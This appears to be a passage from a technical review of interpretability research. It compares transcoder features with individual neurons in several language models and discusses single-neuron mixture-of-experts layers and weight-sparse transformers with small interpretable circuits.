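One transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder vector of one such feature was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, with the largest weights on neurons 5039 (0.68) and 7405 (0.38). The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone, so this feature seems to represent a concept that no single neuron does. Another transcoder, from Google DeepMind, had a feature that closely matched neuron 5039, including its mixture of "red" and "transparent".

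Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence for superposition because it is one example and the "red" features were active together. Still, the example shows why a transcoder feature's resemblance to a neuron isn't evidence that either has a single meaning.

### How many learned features are neurons

That resemblance is common. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. The table shows the share of active features that meet this definition in 13 public transcoders, including a sparser and a denser one for each of two Gemma 3 models.

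| Model | First half of the layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparser | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, denser | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, denser | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |
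| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. By this measure, this holds for seven of the thirteen transcoders. The share is usually lower in the first half of the layers than in the second, but it is not always small there, and in two models it is higher.

Neuron features fire more often than other features, so they make up a much larger share of the activations than of the features. In the sparser transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they account for 7.2% of the features in the second half of the layers but 53% of the active ones.

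A transcoder can learn any directions that help it imitate the block, yet it often learns those of the neurons, which suggests that the neurons are natural units of the block's computation. Two further measurements support this. The first compares how the block's output and the transcoder's output respond to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two responses was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave 0.05.

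The second measurement compares two copies of the same transcoder, trained from different random starting points. Features that reflect real structure in the block should appear in both. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features. In one with a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 48% of those were neuron features.

These two transcoders keep a fixed number of features active at each token. The result is quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these unmatched features, which are probably the best place to look for concepts that no single neuron represents.

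Features that don't closely match neurons may also matter more than single tests suggest. In earlier work, Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removed their contributions in groups:

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
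| nothing | 94.3% |
| 63 features that closely match the neurons | 75.2% |
| 24 features that match less closely | no noticeable change |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |

They regard the 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no effect. But removing them along with the other 63 caused a further 45-point drop. The 24 features evidently contribute something that the 63 can replace. Ablating one group at a time does not detect this kind of redundancy.

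### Predicting the model's output

A model that keeps only its strongest neurons, without any correction, doesn't predict well. We would expect it to predict well if those neurons carried most of what matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the strongest neuron activations in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and discarded the rest. This reproduced each block's output less closely than transcoders did, and the model's next-token predictions also matched the original ones less closely. The error in the block's output was larger than that of always giving the average output.

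Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer and applied it to the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons gave better next-token predictions than the transcoders in this model and others, but still reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

The linear map changes what is being tested, however. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, oᵢ its output vector and W the map, then

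W Σᵢ aᵢ oᵢ = Σᵢ aᵢ (W oᵢ).

Applying the map to the sum is the same as replacing each neuron's output vector oᵢ with W oᵢ. In the corrected model, the original neurons still determine when to write and how much, but the vectors written are different. The good predictions are therefore evidence that the strongest activations contain most of the information the model needs, but weaker evidence that the neurons' original output vectors explain how the model uses it.

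The map was also trained partly to match the original next-token predictions, the measure on which the neurons did better. Giving the transcoders a similar correction would make the comparison fairer. By contrast, on a measure of how completely a graph of active units accounts for an answer, DeepMind's Gemma transcoders did better than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token.

### Experts of a single neuron

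Instead of searching for meaning in existing models, researchers can build models whose sparsity might make them easier to interpret. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes the mixture-of-experts design to its limit by making each expert a single neuron. The layer, called sgatlin, computes

Σᵢ gᵢ (wᵢ · z) oᵢ,

where z is the layer's input and the sum covers only the selected neurons. Each of these has an input vector wᵢ and an output vector oᵢ. A separate gating network gives every neuron a score and selects the eight with the highest scores, and gᵢ is the score of neuron i. The full layer runs several such selections in parallel and adds the results. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are in use at any token.

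The neurons in sgatlin have no activation function, so once the gating network has made its selection, the layer is a linear map built from a few pairs of vectors. With 1.2 billion parameters, sgatlin had a perplexity of 18.2, and adding ReLU, GELU or Swish to its neurons raised this to between 20.6 and 21.1. In comparisons of models with up to 4 billion parameters, sgatlin also had lower perplexity than ordinary MLP blocks for the same training computation.

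Schug tested interpretability only on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and examined sets of neurons rather than single neurons. Schug counted two tokens as similar if the gating network selected similar neurons for them with similar scores. By this measure, the names of characters grouped together near the pronouns, and the forms of "to be" formed their own group. The closest matches for "dog" in one sentence included "cat", "bunny" and "mouse". The closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection with it.

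Some of this grouping is expected, because a word enters the model as the same vector each time and similar words have similar vectors. Running the analysis on ordinary MLP blocks trained on the same stories would help show how much the single-neuron experts add to the grouping.

Schug also tested whether the selections affect what the model predicts. Given "The turtle was", the model should predict "slow". Replacing the selected neurons and their scores with those from a sentence with another noun moved the prediction only moderately towards that noun's adjective. The effect was larger when Schug made the replacement at the noun than at "was".

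sgatlin is extremely sparse and predicts well, and its sets of neurons have some recognisable structure. Whether any single neuron stands for one concept remains untested.

### Sparsity in the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many coordinates.

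Researchers tested weight-sparse and dense language models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average over the training text. Circuits in the weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing a task's circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on that task.

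This test uses the average over general text, whereas the subject–verb agreement test used the average over the task's own sentences. This makes it the harder test, because the circuit has to supply all the information specific to the task, including that a string needs closing.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP block write to two coordinates of the residual stream. The first coordinate is positive after either kind of opening mark, and the second is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

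Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict the model's behavior, and a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible description. The circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They therefore predicted that an extra opening bracket in an earlier comment would cause an error and that a very long list would dilute the signal, and both happened in the full model.

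The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day studying each in detail. Some units had exactly one meaning across the training text, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models.

Activations in these models are only mildly sparse, with one in four nonzero, compared with about one in 200 in the penalised model of Cetin and colleagues. Gao and colleagues report that sparser weights allowed more units to be active before they became polysemantic. Whether a neuron has a clear meaning thus seems to depend on how many connections it has as well as how often it fires.

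| | sgatlin | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | neurons in use at each token | connections, and to a lesser extent activations |
| What the researchers interpreted | sets of neurons | single units and their connections |
| Scale of the interpretability test | four layers, children's stories | small models, 20 Python tasks |
| Cost | lower perplexity for the same training computation | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model |

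Gao and colleagues say that it is still hard to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to match the capabilities of the largest models. They have instead begun training maps between the activations of weight-sparse models and those of existing dense models. They used one of these maps to edit how a four-layer dense model represented the type of quotation mark that had opened a string. The probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply, as it should if the two models represent the quotation mark similarly. A second edit, on another Python task, had a weaker effect.
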